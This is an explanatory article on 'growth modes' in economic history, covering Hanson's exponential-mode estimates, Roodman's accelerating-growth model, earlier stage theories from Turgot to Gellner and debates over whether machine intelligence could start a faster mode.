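# Growth modes: foraging, farming, industry and machine intelligence as ways of accumulating and applying knowledge

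## What is a growth mode?

A growth mode is a long period in which an economy grows at a roughly steady rate set by one dominant mechanism. Economists who use the term usually count three in the human past: foraging, farming and industry. World output grew far faster under farming than under foraging, and far faster still under industry. Each transition took less time than the previous economy had taken to double in size. Some of these economists expect a fourth mode, in which machines can do nearly all the work that people now do. A stronger version of the idea attributes the differences in growth to how foragers, farmers and industrial societies built up skills and know-how, passed them on and used them.

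### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each equal period, as money does in an account with a fixed interest rate. The yearly increases get larger because the percentage applies to everything already there. A quantity that starts at X and grows continuously at rate g reaches X·e^(gt) after t years, where e is about 2.718.

Such a quantity has a constant doubling time. Setting e^(gT) equal to 2 and solving for T gives ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 divided by g. The starting size drops out of the formula, so going from one million to two million takes as long as going from one billion to two billion. Turned round, the formula gives a growth rate for any doubling time. An economy that doubles every 900 years grows at 0.69/900, which is about 0.00077, or 0.08% a year. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows at 0.69/15, or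 about 4.6% a year. (Adding the growth once a year instead of continuously makes that 4.7%, a difference too small to matter here.)

A village of 1,000 people growing at 0.08% a year gains less than one person a year. After 50 years it has about 1,040 people, and its residents would have no reason to think it was growing. At 4.6% a year, the same village would gain 46 people in its first year and pass 2,000 within 16 years.

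An alternative to exponential growth in this field is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with size. If two isolated villages each grow at 1% a year, their combined population also grows at 1% a year, so exponential growth requires no contact between the parts. When growth speeds up with size, the parts must be affecting one another, for instance by copying each other's inventions. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces this point to a 1960 article on world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. A hyperbolic curve has no single doubling time, since every doubling takes less time than the last, and taken literally it reaches infinity on a finite date.

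### World product, and why population stands in for it

World product is the value of everything produced in the world in a year. *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum by the economist Robin Hanson, gives bananas, submarines and magazine articles as examples. Statisticians calculate world product by adding up every country's gross domestic product, which counts only the value added at each stage of production, so the flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted twice. They also have to adjust for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries. A common unit is the international dollar, a hypothetical currency. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* explains that one international dollar buys the same quantity of goods anywhere as one US dollar buys in the United States in a chosen base year.

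Only ten countries had official estimates of their national income before the Second World War, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). For the centuries before 1820, the fullest evidence is on population. Maddison argued that population also matters more for those centuries, because growth then consisted mainly of more people and only a little of more output per person. By his estimates, world output rose nearly sevenfold between the year 1 and 1820, while population rose four and a half times and output per person by about half. Between 1820 and 2001, world output rose more than fiftyfold, with population up sixfold and output per person ninefold. The early figures for output per person involve a good deal of conjecture, but if they are roughly right, population growth is a fair guide to the growth of the world economy before about 1800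 and a poor one afterwards.

The usual explanation is that people lived under Malthusian conditions, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus. Suppose farmers start growing a better crop. For a while each family eats better, more children survive, and the population rises. But land is limited, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Output per person falls until births and deaths balance again, leaving a larger population that lives near subsistence, about as poor as before.

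De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) assembled the series of ancient world product on which Hanson relied. In a reprint published by Equitable Growth, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), De Long added a short argument that nearly all of the time since the invention of agriculture fits the Malthusian description. A preindustrial population with plenty of food and other resources roughly doubles every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did, which means growth of about 2.5% a year. Between 5000 BC and 1345, the world's population grew by only about 0.07% a year, which De Long attributes to scarcity. War or disease could also explain such slow growth, so his argument depends in good part on evidence from skeletons. Adult men in preindustrial societies averaged about 63 inches in height, against 69 inches both before agriculture and today,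 and their bones and teeth show signs of malnutrition as well as infection.

Some estimates show income per head rising well before industry. Maddison, who rejected the view of European history as "centuries of Malthusian torpor" followed by a sudden take-off, estimated that income per head tripled in Western Europe between 1000 and 1820 and rose by a third in China. In Hanson (2000), output per head starts to rise around 1500. Population is therefore only an approximate measure of total output, and it became less accurate in the last centuries before industry.

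Under Malthusian conditions, a society that learns to get more out of its land ends up with more people, so population is a rough measure of what people know how to do. It is rough because population also grows when people take existing skills into empty land. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) therefore took population to reflect territory settled and capital accumulated as well as technology adopted.

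### The three modes

The doubling times below are Hanson's estimates, made by fitting curves to a revised version of De Long's series. They vary with the curve chosen.

| Mode | Roughly when | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | from 2 million to 10,000 years ago | about 250,000 years | about 0.0003% |
| Farming | from 10,000 years ago to the past few centuries | about 900 years | about 0.08% |
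| Industry | the past few centuries | about 15 years | about 4.6% |

Growth sped up by a factor of roughly 250 with farming and roughly 60 with industry. According to Hanson, nearly all innovations, including famous ones like fire, writing, plastics and computers, happen within a growth mode and don't change its growth rate.

A doubling time over such a long period is an average, which can be calculated from the population at any two dates. Hanson takes the forager population to have grown from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings of about 230,000 years each. The average would be the same if the population had stayed flat for most of that time and then shot up, so it cannot show that growth was steady. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats steady growth as a hypothesis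 and calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". His hypothesis is that the capacity to support people grew smoothly, even if occasional disasters kept the actual population below it.

At the other end of the table, the doubling time of 15 years fits the decades after 1950 better than it fits the present. Maddison estimates that world product grew 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and about 3% a year from 1973 to 2001. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for that year and 3.4% for the next, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At those rates the world economy doubles in 20 to 22 years. "Roughly steady" growth must therefore allow for such swings, though the difference between 15 and 22 years is small compared with the difference between either figure and 900.

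### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of growth modes tend to mix three claims that a person can accept or reject separately. The first is that history contains distinct periods of roughly steady growth, for which the relevant evidence is population and output series. The second, about causes, is that each period had its own way of accumulating and applying knowledge. Archaeology and the history of science provide the relevant evidence here. The third is a forecast that machine intelligence would start another period, with growth again much faster than before, and the economics of automation is relevant to assessing it.

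Distinct periods could exist without distinct ways of handling knowledge. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, studied a single growth model that reproduces thousands of years in which living standards barely moved, although technology and population were rising, and then a dramatic improvement within two centuries. Jones was explaining living standards, so his model does not confirm Hanson's steady growth rates for world product, but it does show that one model can produce what looks like two eras. Hanson also explains the late arrival of faster modes without referring to learning. He suggests that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, and such a threshold could apply to almost anything. He does propose that industry differs from farming in how knowledge spreads, through networks of specialists instead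 of the older movement of seeds and tools from place to place, but he says that his data support this "only weakly".

Foragers, farmers and industrial societies may well have learned in different ways even if growth within each era was very uneven. If forager numbers rose and crashed with the climate for two million years, for example, a constant doubling time would describe them poorly, but the way foragers taught their children would be just as distinctive.

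Even if the periods and their separate ways of handling knowledge are real, machine intelligence might not start another mode. Hanson concedes that increasingly capable machines have replaced and assisted people for centuries without causing explosive growth, and that the economy may be nearing fundamental limits that rule out any faster mode. Artificial intelligence could be a very good industrial technology that raises output without changing the character of growth. Or a faster mode could come from a different source, such as a new way of organising societies.

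The last two transitions are a small sample from which to predict the next. Hanson reasons that if the next one resembled them, the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.) In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls this a reasonable best guess but sees no very strong reason to expect successive modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed.

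One can also expect much faster growth without dividing history into modes. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted one smoothly accelerating curve to world product since 10,000 BC. On logarithmic scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as only small deviations from such a curve. Extended forward, the fitted model has world product reaching infinity, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He considers artificial intelligence the most likely cause of a great increase, and thinks collapse is also possible.

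Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* makes another argument, which doesn't rely on long-run history. It starts from standard growth models and supposes that machines can substitute very effectively for workers. Output then funds more machines, which produce more output, and the models typically predict explosive growth. If history contains no modes, machine intelligence cannot begin the next one, and the forecast is only about how fast the economy will grow. Karnofsky finds that forecast plausible whether past growth accelerated continuously or came in separate modes, though he thinks the case for it would be somewhat weaker if growth came in modes. He also suspects that better data might show a mixture, with continuous acceleration in some periods and abrupt changes of mode in others.

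## Where did the idea of growth modes come from?

Hanson worked out his growth rates between 1998 and 2000, but the division of history into foraging, farming and industry has much older roots. Eighteenth-century writers used similar stages to explain why laws and governments differ. Population researchers later noticed that the human population had grown in surges that roughly matched the stages. In the late twentieth century, two American scholars divided history by how people think instead of how they get food, and arrived at similar periods.

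### Hunters, herders, farmers and merchants

The French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later finance minister, sketched one of the earliest versions around 1750 in *Notes on Universal History*, where he defined each stage by how people got their food. Each hunting family needs a vast territory, so hunters scatter, and Turgot reported nations of only fifteen or twenty men among the hunters of America. Herding begins wherever people find animals they can tame, and a herd feeds more people than it takes to guard it. When herders settle on fertile land they take up farming, which supports still more people who do other work. Those people build towns, trade and practise crafts, and Turgot concluded that progress became "more rapid and of every kind".

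Turgot had no figures for this, but he was already claiming that farming changed the speed of history. He also argued that people can put their ideas into signs and pass them on, so each generation inherits more than the last. He thought even war sped this up, because conquest mixed peoples who would otherwise have stayed apart, each limited to its own ideas.

Adam Smith taught a similar scheme at Glasgow. According to Liberty Fund's *Millar and the Distinction of Ranks*, he was lecturing on the history of justice and rights in 1751, and student transcripts from the 1760s contain four ages: hunters, shepherds, agriculture and commerce. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith and Stadial Theory* describes the example he used in teaching, in which a group of people settle on an uninhabited island and at first live by hunting. As their numbers grow, game runs short and they tame animals. When the herds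 no longer feed everyone, they plant crops, and later they specialise and exchange what they make. In this example, population growth forces people to adopt better methods. In the Malthusian account, better methods increase the population, and both effects can operate together.

Menudo, in *Turgot, Smith and Steuart on Stadial Histories*, finds no proof that either Turgot or Smith influenced the other. They also disagreed about what turned a farming society into a commercial one. Turgot credited accumulated capital, and Smith credited the market. Historians still argue over whether the two men meant that production explains law and government, or used the four stages as a convenient way of arranging a story. Menudo leans towards the first view. He also points out that these writers were trying to explain three centuries of expanding commerce and manufacturing in Europe, and did not perceive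 growth in production.

### Inventions, cities and armies

In *Ancient Society* (1877), the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan divided history into savagery, barbarism and civilisation, and split the first two into lower, middle and upper levels. A people moved up a level when it acquired a particular invention, such as the bow and arrow, pottery, iron smelting or a phonetic alphabet. Morgan thought progress was roughly geometrical, because each piece of knowledge helps people gain more. He guessed that if humanity was 100,000 years old, savagery had lasted 60,000 years, barbarism 35,000 and civilisation 5,000. The idea that each stage is shorter than the one before is therefore more than a century older than Hanson's paper, though Morgan didn't measure population or output.

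The archaeologist Gordon Childe added population growth to the idea. *Man Makes Himself* (1936) describes a Neolithic revolution, in which people began to produce their food, and an urban revolution, in which farmers' surpluses supported full-time smiths, traders, priests and officials. Childe suspected that a drying climate had started the Neolithic revolution by crowding people, plants and animals together around water. To explain the urban revolution, he stressed irrigation and the need to import metal and stone, which rewarded large, organised communities. He modelled both on the Industrial Revolution. Britain's population had begun to grow much faster in the late eighteenth century, and Childe proposed to judge earlier revolutions by whether they too had helped people to multiply.

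Childe believed that the growth of knowledge slowed once cities existed. He listed more than a dozen major inventions from the two thousand years before about 3000 BC, including the plough, the wheeled cart and the sailing boat. For the two thousand years after 2600 BC he could find only four of similar importance, among them the alphabet and a cheap way to smelt iron. He thought this was because the new ruling classes commanded so much labour that they had little reason to want labour-saving devices. Any such count depends on which inventions one considers major, but if Childe was even roughly right, the farming era contained a burst of invention and then a long lull, which an average growth rate for the whole era would hide.

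Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist, came closest to the modern version of the three eras. *Plough, Sword and Book* (1988) distinguishes hunting and gathering, agrarian and industrial societies by how they arranged production, coercion and knowledge. In Gellner's account, agrarian societies came under the control of warriors and priests because farmers stored food that others could seize. A man in such a society usually did better by gaining power than by inventing something. Industrial society, by contrast, depends on continual growth in knowledge and output. Gellner denied that any law drives societies from one stage to the next. He thought Europe had escaped from agrarian society through an unlikely combination of circumstances, which would make that transition a poor guide to whether there will be another.

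### Three surges of population

In 1960 the American ecologist Edward Deevey published "The Human Population" in *Scientific American*. He described three surges in human numbers, which followed the making of tools, the adoption of farming, and the rise of science and industry. His graph uses logarithmic scales for both population and time, so the last thousand years take up as much room as long stretches of prehistory. It shows the population climbing in three steps, each of which levels off before the next begins.

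The levelling may be an effect of the graph's scale. Hanson observed that many people who drew such graphs described them as showing growth followed by near-stability, and seem not to have realised that the curves could be simple exponentials. A farming population that doubles every 900 years would double ten times between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, but only once between 1,000 and 100 years ago. Both periods have the same width on Deevey's kind of graph, because each ends ten times closer to the present than it began, so growth at a constant rate looks like a surge and then a plateau.

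The Italian economic historian Carlo Cipolla built *The Economic History of World Population* (1962) around two revolutions, agricultural and industrial, and defined them by energy. Farmers control plants and animals, which turn sunlight into food and muscle power. Industrial societies add engines, which turn coal and oil into motion. Hanson cites Cipolla for the sequence of three eras, each growing faster than the last.

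The researchers Jesse Ausubel and Perrin Meyer had already wondered in 1994 whether a fourth surge was beginning. They suggested that an "information" pulse might raise the world's population another tenfold, but Hanson notes that they took the idea no further. They forecast how large the population might become but not how fast it would grow.

### Ranks of thought

The linguist David Hays and William Benzon, once a student in his seminars at Buffalo, started from Walter Wiora's *The Four Ages of Music*, which divides musical history into ages of rhythm, melody, harmony and a modern mixture of everything. Benzon showed the book to Hays and asked, "Isn't everything like that?" Hays recalls the exchange in a 1993 book on technology, part of which Benzon republished as *Cognitive evolution over the longue durée* (2018). They called the stages in their own theory ranks, and *The Evolution of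 Cognition* (Benzon and Hays, 1990) describes a characteristic process of thought for each rank. The dates below come from Benzon's guide to the theory (2014).

| Rank | Medium | New process of thought | Rough age in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech | Abstraction, by means of metaphor | 50,000 |
| 2 | Writing | Rationalisation, by defining words with other words | 5,000 |
| 3 | Calculation | Theorisation, by means of algorithms (step-by-step procedures) | 500 |
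| 4 | Computation | Model building, by means of control | 50 |

A higher rank takes the methods of the previous rank as its material. For example, someone who can write down an argument can examine its words and ask what each one means. Hays thought that convenient written numerals played a similar role in Renaissance Florence, where they made businesses easier to manage and, a little later, helped science to start. He thought Europeans had built a more complex technology because the Victorians taught some of their children how to learn, a skill anyone can acquire if they start young enough. He rejected the Victorians' own explanation, which was that Europeans had better brains.

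The futurist Toffler described agricultural, industrial and electronic "waves", which Benzon matches to ranks 2, 3 and 4. Benzon complains that Toffler had no explanation for the waves beyond the metaphor, but concedes that rank theory also explains little about how one rank gives way to another. It describes what people could do with their minds at each rank much better than it explains why they moved to the next.

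The tenfold steps in the table are also less regular than they look. Benzon and Hays credit ancient Greece with the first rationalisation, and Greek philosophy is about 2,500 years old. In a later working paper, *Stagnation and Beyond*, Benzon places the start of rank 4 in the late nineteenth century, well over 50 years ago, and calls the numbers very rough. He also doubts that the intervals can keep shrinking, because people have to think up each new system and must first get beyond the one they grew up with. That reason would not necessarily hold for a rank developed by machines. Benzon's theory leaves room for further ranks, and he regards the technological "singularity" that some futurists predict as one of these.

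*Stagnation and Beyond* also describes growth as slowing before the next era begins, whereas under Hanson's hypothesis a mode keeps its pace until a faster one overtakes it. Economists have found that new ideas now take more and more research effort. Benzon interprets this as the flattening top of an S-shaped curve, reached when people have found nearly everything that one way of thinking can reveal.

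### Hanson's growth rates

Hanson acknowledged borrowing mostly from population studies and economics. The bibliography of his May 2000 version includes Deevey and Cipolla, but not Hays, Benzon or any of the stage theorists from Turgot to Gellner. Rank theory seems to have been a parallel development and not one of his sources. On knowledge, he drew on the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who had counted scientific journals and found that their number doubled about every 15 years.

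Hanson first used "modes" to mean two regimes of investment, not historical eras. In June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) described a slow-growth mode, in which people's impatience to consume limits how much they invest, and a fast-growth mode, in which returns are so high that the only limit is the world's wealth. That same month, in a short mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he said that long-term economic history looked like a sequence of exponential growth modes. He suggested that within about 50 years the economy might move to a faster mode, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

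The first version of the longer paper dates from September 1998. By March 2000 it was titled *Could It Happen Again?*. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the mailing list that the paper "basically" predicted a singularity within the next century. In April, Hanson announced another revision, which used De Long's new series for world product. The May version put the next doubling time as low as two weeks. In the December abstract, Hanson described a doubling time "measured in days, not years", but now wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" it.

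The forecast changed so much partly because it depends on the mathematical method used to join the eras. In the May version, the simplest method gives possible doubling times from about 18 days to four years, while the method Hanson preferred gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks from the same data.

In the late 1980s, the economists Day and Walter built a formal model of history in phases. They linked population, technology and social infrastructure in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, and calculated the chances that a society would switch to another phase or collapse. Hanson believed that nobody had formally modelled long-run history as a sequence of exponential modes, but his addition to this earlier work was narrower. He estimated a constant growth rate for each era from world totals, and extrapolated from those rates to an era that had not happened yet.

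### Growth modes in the debate about AI

The idea reached many more readers when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to open *Superintelligence*, his bestselling book about the dangers of advanced AI. Bostrom (2014) measured growth by how long humanity took to become productive enough to support another million people at subsistence. A few hundred thousand years ago this took about a million years. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and by the time he wrote it took ninety minutes. These figures reflect the economy's much larger size as well as its faster growth rate, so they make the acceleration look larger than the growth rates alone would. His explanation of the farming speed-up resembles Turgot's: more people had more ideas, and denser settlement spread those ideas and allowed some people to specialise.

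Bostrom then repeated Hanson's figures and the implied doubling time of about two weeks. He suggested that people persuaded by such figures might find it hard to imagine an economy growing that fast without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. He used growth modes to make a drastic change seem less strange, but he placed little weight on the pattern and rested his main argument on other grounds. He wrote that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

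Roodman, in his work for Open Philanthropy, names Hanson's paper as one of the influences on his own single-curve model. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* keeps the three eras and asks whether AI could open a fourth. It expects growth of more than 10% a year and a doubling time measured in years, whereas Hanson expected weeks. Forecasts based on the same three eras can differ this much, so the pattern constrains them very little.

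### Societies that mixed, skipped and reversed the stages

Stage theorists usually arranged living societies from simple to complex and assumed that the complex ones had once resembled the simple ones. The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked this method in 1896, in "The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology". He argued that similar customs can have different histories. Some clans formed when separate groups joined and others when a single tribe split, so finding clans in two places does not show that both peoples passed through the same stage. Morgan's scheme also produced some odd rankings, such as putting most Polynesians in middle savagery, below every people that made pottery, although Hawaiians had irrigated fields and powerful chiefs.

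Archaeologists have since found many cases that don't fit. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott describes people in southern Mesopotamia who lived in settled villages and combined fishing, hunting, herding and planting long before any state existed there. Early states often broke up, and some of their subjects went back to herding or foraging. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow collected similar examples in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). For instance, the ancestors of the people who built Stonehenge had grown cereals, but from about 3300 BC people in Britain largely stopped growing them and gathered hazelnuts instead, while still keeping cattle and pigs.

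Hays anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that "mixture is the rule" as soon as any advance occurs, and he quoted two archaeologists who preferred the term "levels" for the same reason. He still thought that a new rank, once established, affected everyone who had even remote contact with it.

Hanson assumes less than this, because his claim is about the world total. Suppose births raise the number of farmers by 0.10% a year and 0.02% of farmers return to foraging each year. The farming population still grows by 0.08% a year, Hanson's rate for the whole era, and eventually outnumbers the foragers. Some peoples can therefore skip farming or abandon it without changing the outcome, which is a sound answer to Boas.

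Separate setbacks tend to cancel out in a total across societies, but this works less well when many societies decline together, as they did during the plague of the fourteenth century. Hanson found that his curves missed fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, about as long as the farming economy took to double. Growth in the farming era could therefore be steady only when averaged over several thousand years.

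Scott estimates that the world's population grew only from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to about 5 million in 5000 BC, and he blames the diseases that spread through crowded settlements. But the total would also have reached 5 million if the number of foragers had stayed at 4 million while 21,000 farmers doubled in number every 900 years, reaching a million by 5000 BC. We therefore can't tell from world totals whether farming populations grew quickly from the start or stagnated until something else changed. The totals are also very uncertain. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay critical of such extrapolations, concludes that we are in "significant ignorance" about growth rates before modern times.

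World totals do not support the stronger claim that each era had its own way of handling knowledge. If people fished, planted and herded in the same year, and moved between villages, states and open country, then "farming" covers many ways of learning and teaching, any of which might account for faster growth.

There was also no single world economy for most of this history. Any world total for the years before 1492 combines the Americas and Eurasia, which had almost no contact. People began farming independently in several regions, and cities followed in both hemispheres, so the cause was probably something more general than local luck. But industry began only once and spread from there, so there is no second case for testing Gellner's suspicion that it was a fluke.

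## How are the doubling times estimated, and how good is the evidence?

Hanson calculated his doubling times by fitting curves to 54 estimates of world product, the oldest for two million years ago. Only the most recent come from anything like national accounts. The rest are population estimates that De Long converted into output, so an error in the population estimate for 5000 BC also distorts the estimate of economic growth.

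### From population to output

De Long took his population figures from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who had used Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* back to 10,000 BC and Deevey's numbers for three earlier dates. To estimate income per head, De Long assumed that a relation seen from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War also held in ancient times. In that period, population had grown faster when incomes were higher. According to Roodman, who reconstructed the calculation, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. Since ancient populations hardly grew, this method puts their incomes close to subsistence.

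Roodman doubts this step, because the nineteenth-century world was escaping from Malthusian conditions and the ancient world was not. The results also disagree with Maddison's later estimates, in which income per head falls slightly from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rises to $566 by 1500. De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494 by 1000 and then hardly changing. In Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, an ancient historian objects to the idea that incomes stayed flat until 1800. These disputes matter less for an average over the whole farming era. Hanson estimates that world product doubled between seven and eight times in that era. An error of 50% in income at one end would add or remove only about 0.6 of a doubling.

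De Long adjusted the modern figures too. Official statistics miss many improvements in quality and variety, so he assumed that output grew four times as much between 1800 and 2000 as they imply. Spread evenly over the period, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Hanson used the adjusted series. Without the adjustment, a doubling time of 15 years would be nearly 18. Roodman left the adjustment out because goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and he could not say by how much. When De Long reprinted the paper with Equitable Growth, he wrote that his thinking on some issues had changed since 1998.

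For the foraging era, Hanson discarded Deevey's three figures as "forty year old speculations" and substituted two newer ones. A genetic study by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues suggested a population of about 10,000 around 2 million BC. Kenneth Weiss estimated about half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC, and Hanson dated this figure to 750,000 BC in his data.

### The forager doubling time, worked by hand

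The forager doubling time can be estimated without fitting a curve. The population rose from 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, a 400-fold increase. That is ln 400 / ln 2, or about 8.6 doublings, which gives the familiar figure of roughly 230,000 years per doubling.

Changing the inputs has little effect on this average. Roodman gives Hanson's starting population as 20,000, which removes exactly one doubling and lengthens the doubling time to about 260,000 years. Deevey's figure of 125,000 people in 1 million BC gives five doublings in 990,000 years, or one every 198,000 years.

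The evidence that growth was steady is much weaker, because it depends on Weiss's half million. With that figure, the population doubles about every 220,000 years before 750,000 BC and every 250,000 years afterwards, which does look steady. But Roodman noticed that Weiss's own inputs, 34.5 million square kilometres of inhabited land with 0.28 people on each, multiply to 9.65 million people. If that is the right total, the population then fell by more than half before farming began. (The mistake could instead be in the density, in which case half a million might still be right.)

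Roodman went back to Deevey's figures because he thought nobody had obviously improved on them. They show growth speeding up, as the doubling time between Deevey's dates falls from about 230,000 years to 160,000, and then to less than 60,000 in the last interval before 10,000 BC. Roodman points out that genetic evidence measures the breeding population from which living people descend, which may have been much smaller than the total population. Hawks and colleagues said only that they could not reject exponential growth.

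### Two fits to the same series

The fitted figures below all come from the May 2000 version of Hanson's paper. The abstract of the December 2000 version describes the same two kinds of fit but gives only round numbers, with each mode growing a hundred times faster than its predecessor and enlarging world product by a factor of a few hundred.

The simpler fit treats world product as the sum of several economies, each with its own starting size and constant growth rate. A large, slow-growing economy makes up most of the total at first, and a small, fast-growing one eventually overtakes it. Hanson looked for the sizes and rates that brought the total closest to the data. He compared logarithms, so that a 10% error counts the same in 5000 BC as in 2000. The dates in the table show when each economy became the largest.

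| | Sum of four exponentials | Three modes with adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BC | 909 years, from 4856 BC |
| Unexplained | 58 years, from 1730 | none |
| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The 58-year term is the largest from 1730 to 1903, a period that includes everything usually called the Industrial Revolution, yet Hanson labelled it with question marks and offered no natural interpretation. He suspected that it appeared only because farming gave way to industry more slowly than a simple sum allows. Leaving it out made the fit visibly much worse. Taken literally, the fit has four human growth modes.

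Hanson preferred the other fit, a CES combination in which an extra parameter for each transition sets how gradually one mode replaces another. It has as many adjustable parameters as the four-term sum, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller, a modest improvement. The 58-year term disappears, but industry now has a doubling time of 6.3 years, a rate the world economy has never reached. Hanson explains in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the transition is not over and growth is still slowly approaching this rate. The usual figure of 15 years for industry therefore comes from the simple sum and observed growth, not from Hanson's preferred fit.

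When two modes contribute equally, the model's growth rate is the average of their separate rates. The preferred fit has farming and industry contributing equally in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year, the average of 0.08% and 11%. It also implies growth of about 3.7% in 1950 and 5% in 2000. Measured growth instead fell from nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 to a little over 3% now. Adding 0.7 percentage points for unmeasured quality, as De Long did, raises the current rate only to about 4%. The past quarter century is therefore evidence against the 6.3-year doubling time, although a long slump in an otherwise correct trend would look the same.

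Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The four-term sum then predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and in De Long's series it grew 37-fold. The match is impressive, even though Hanson chose the type of curve after seeing the whole series. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, because in that fit industry did not become dominant until around 2060. Its industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years, so Hanson concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates.

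### One continuous acceleration

Hanson also tried a hyperbola, which fitted much worse. Its average error was 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison favours his models because they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. A model with more adjustable numbers will usually pass closer to the 54 data points, whether or not it describes what happened.

Kremer argued in 1993 that growth accelerates continuously because more people produce more ideas. His model and Roodman's both reduce to an equation in which the growth rate equals s·yᴮ, where y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. For any B above 0, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Kremer estimated B for population at between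 1.0 and 1.2. Roodman's preferred estimate for world product since 10,000 BC is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or an early invention affects everything that follows. Starting from 10,000 BC, one of his simulated histories explodes by 3000 BC, while others still have not by AD 5000. Actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. The model does badly with the deeper past. When Roodman includes Deevey's three early figures, the model gives the humans of 1 million BC a 98% chance of never taking off. He prefers to leave those figures out, partly because he thinks the evolution of language changed how innovations spread.

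Roodman then tested whether the Industrial Revolution could be an ordinary fluctuation around the curve. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where the new observation fell among the model's predictions. According to his less technical account for Open Philanthropy, world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This is good evidence for a separate industrial mode, especially because he had set out to model history with a single curve.

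The date at which Roodman's curve reaches infinity also changes with the data. The median year was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so 19 more years of data made the date 16 years later. Using De Long's series up to 2000, Roodman got 2022. Von Foerster and his colleagues named Friday 13 November 2026 as the day the population would become infinite, but population growth has fallen by half since its peak in 1968.

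Graphs are a poor way to choose between the two readings. Accelerating growth looks like a straight line if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the years remaining until some future date, but how straight it looks depends on the date chosen. One commenter on *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* moved the date to 2050 or 2100 and found that a straight line passed close to the most recent points. Hanson avoided the problem by also plotting growth rates against the size of the economy. That graph is noisier, but he saw rough steps in it, as one would expect from separate modes.

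Where industry began is another argument against Kremer. A participant in the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* notes that it began in Europe, not in China or India, and within Europe in Britain and the Netherlands, not in France or Spain. If population drove progress, we would expect the larger countries to lead. Kremer's defenders can fairly reply that ideas travel, so what matters is the number of people in contact with one another. But industry took a long time to spread, which is hard to explain if ideas travelled easily.

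### Why the early figures cannot decide

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He rejected it, mainly because the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up in the long period before industry. His argument weakens Roodman's case less than Kremer's, because Roodman's B of 0.55 means that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, but less than proportionally.

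Population estimates are uncertain by 75% either way for the year 1 and by 100% for 10,000 BC, according to a database that Roodman used to weight his observations. If the figure at the start of a thousand-year interval is half the true value, growth over that interval will seem faster than it was by 0.07 percentage points a year, which is nearly as much as Hanson's 0.08% rate for the entire farming era. An error of that size could make steady growth look like acceleration, or hide real acceleration.

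Roodman tested the effect of errors by raising or lowering all the early figures together, which moved the median explosion year only between 2043 and 2050. He did not test the effect of some figures being too high and others too low, and such errors would do the most to hide the pattern.

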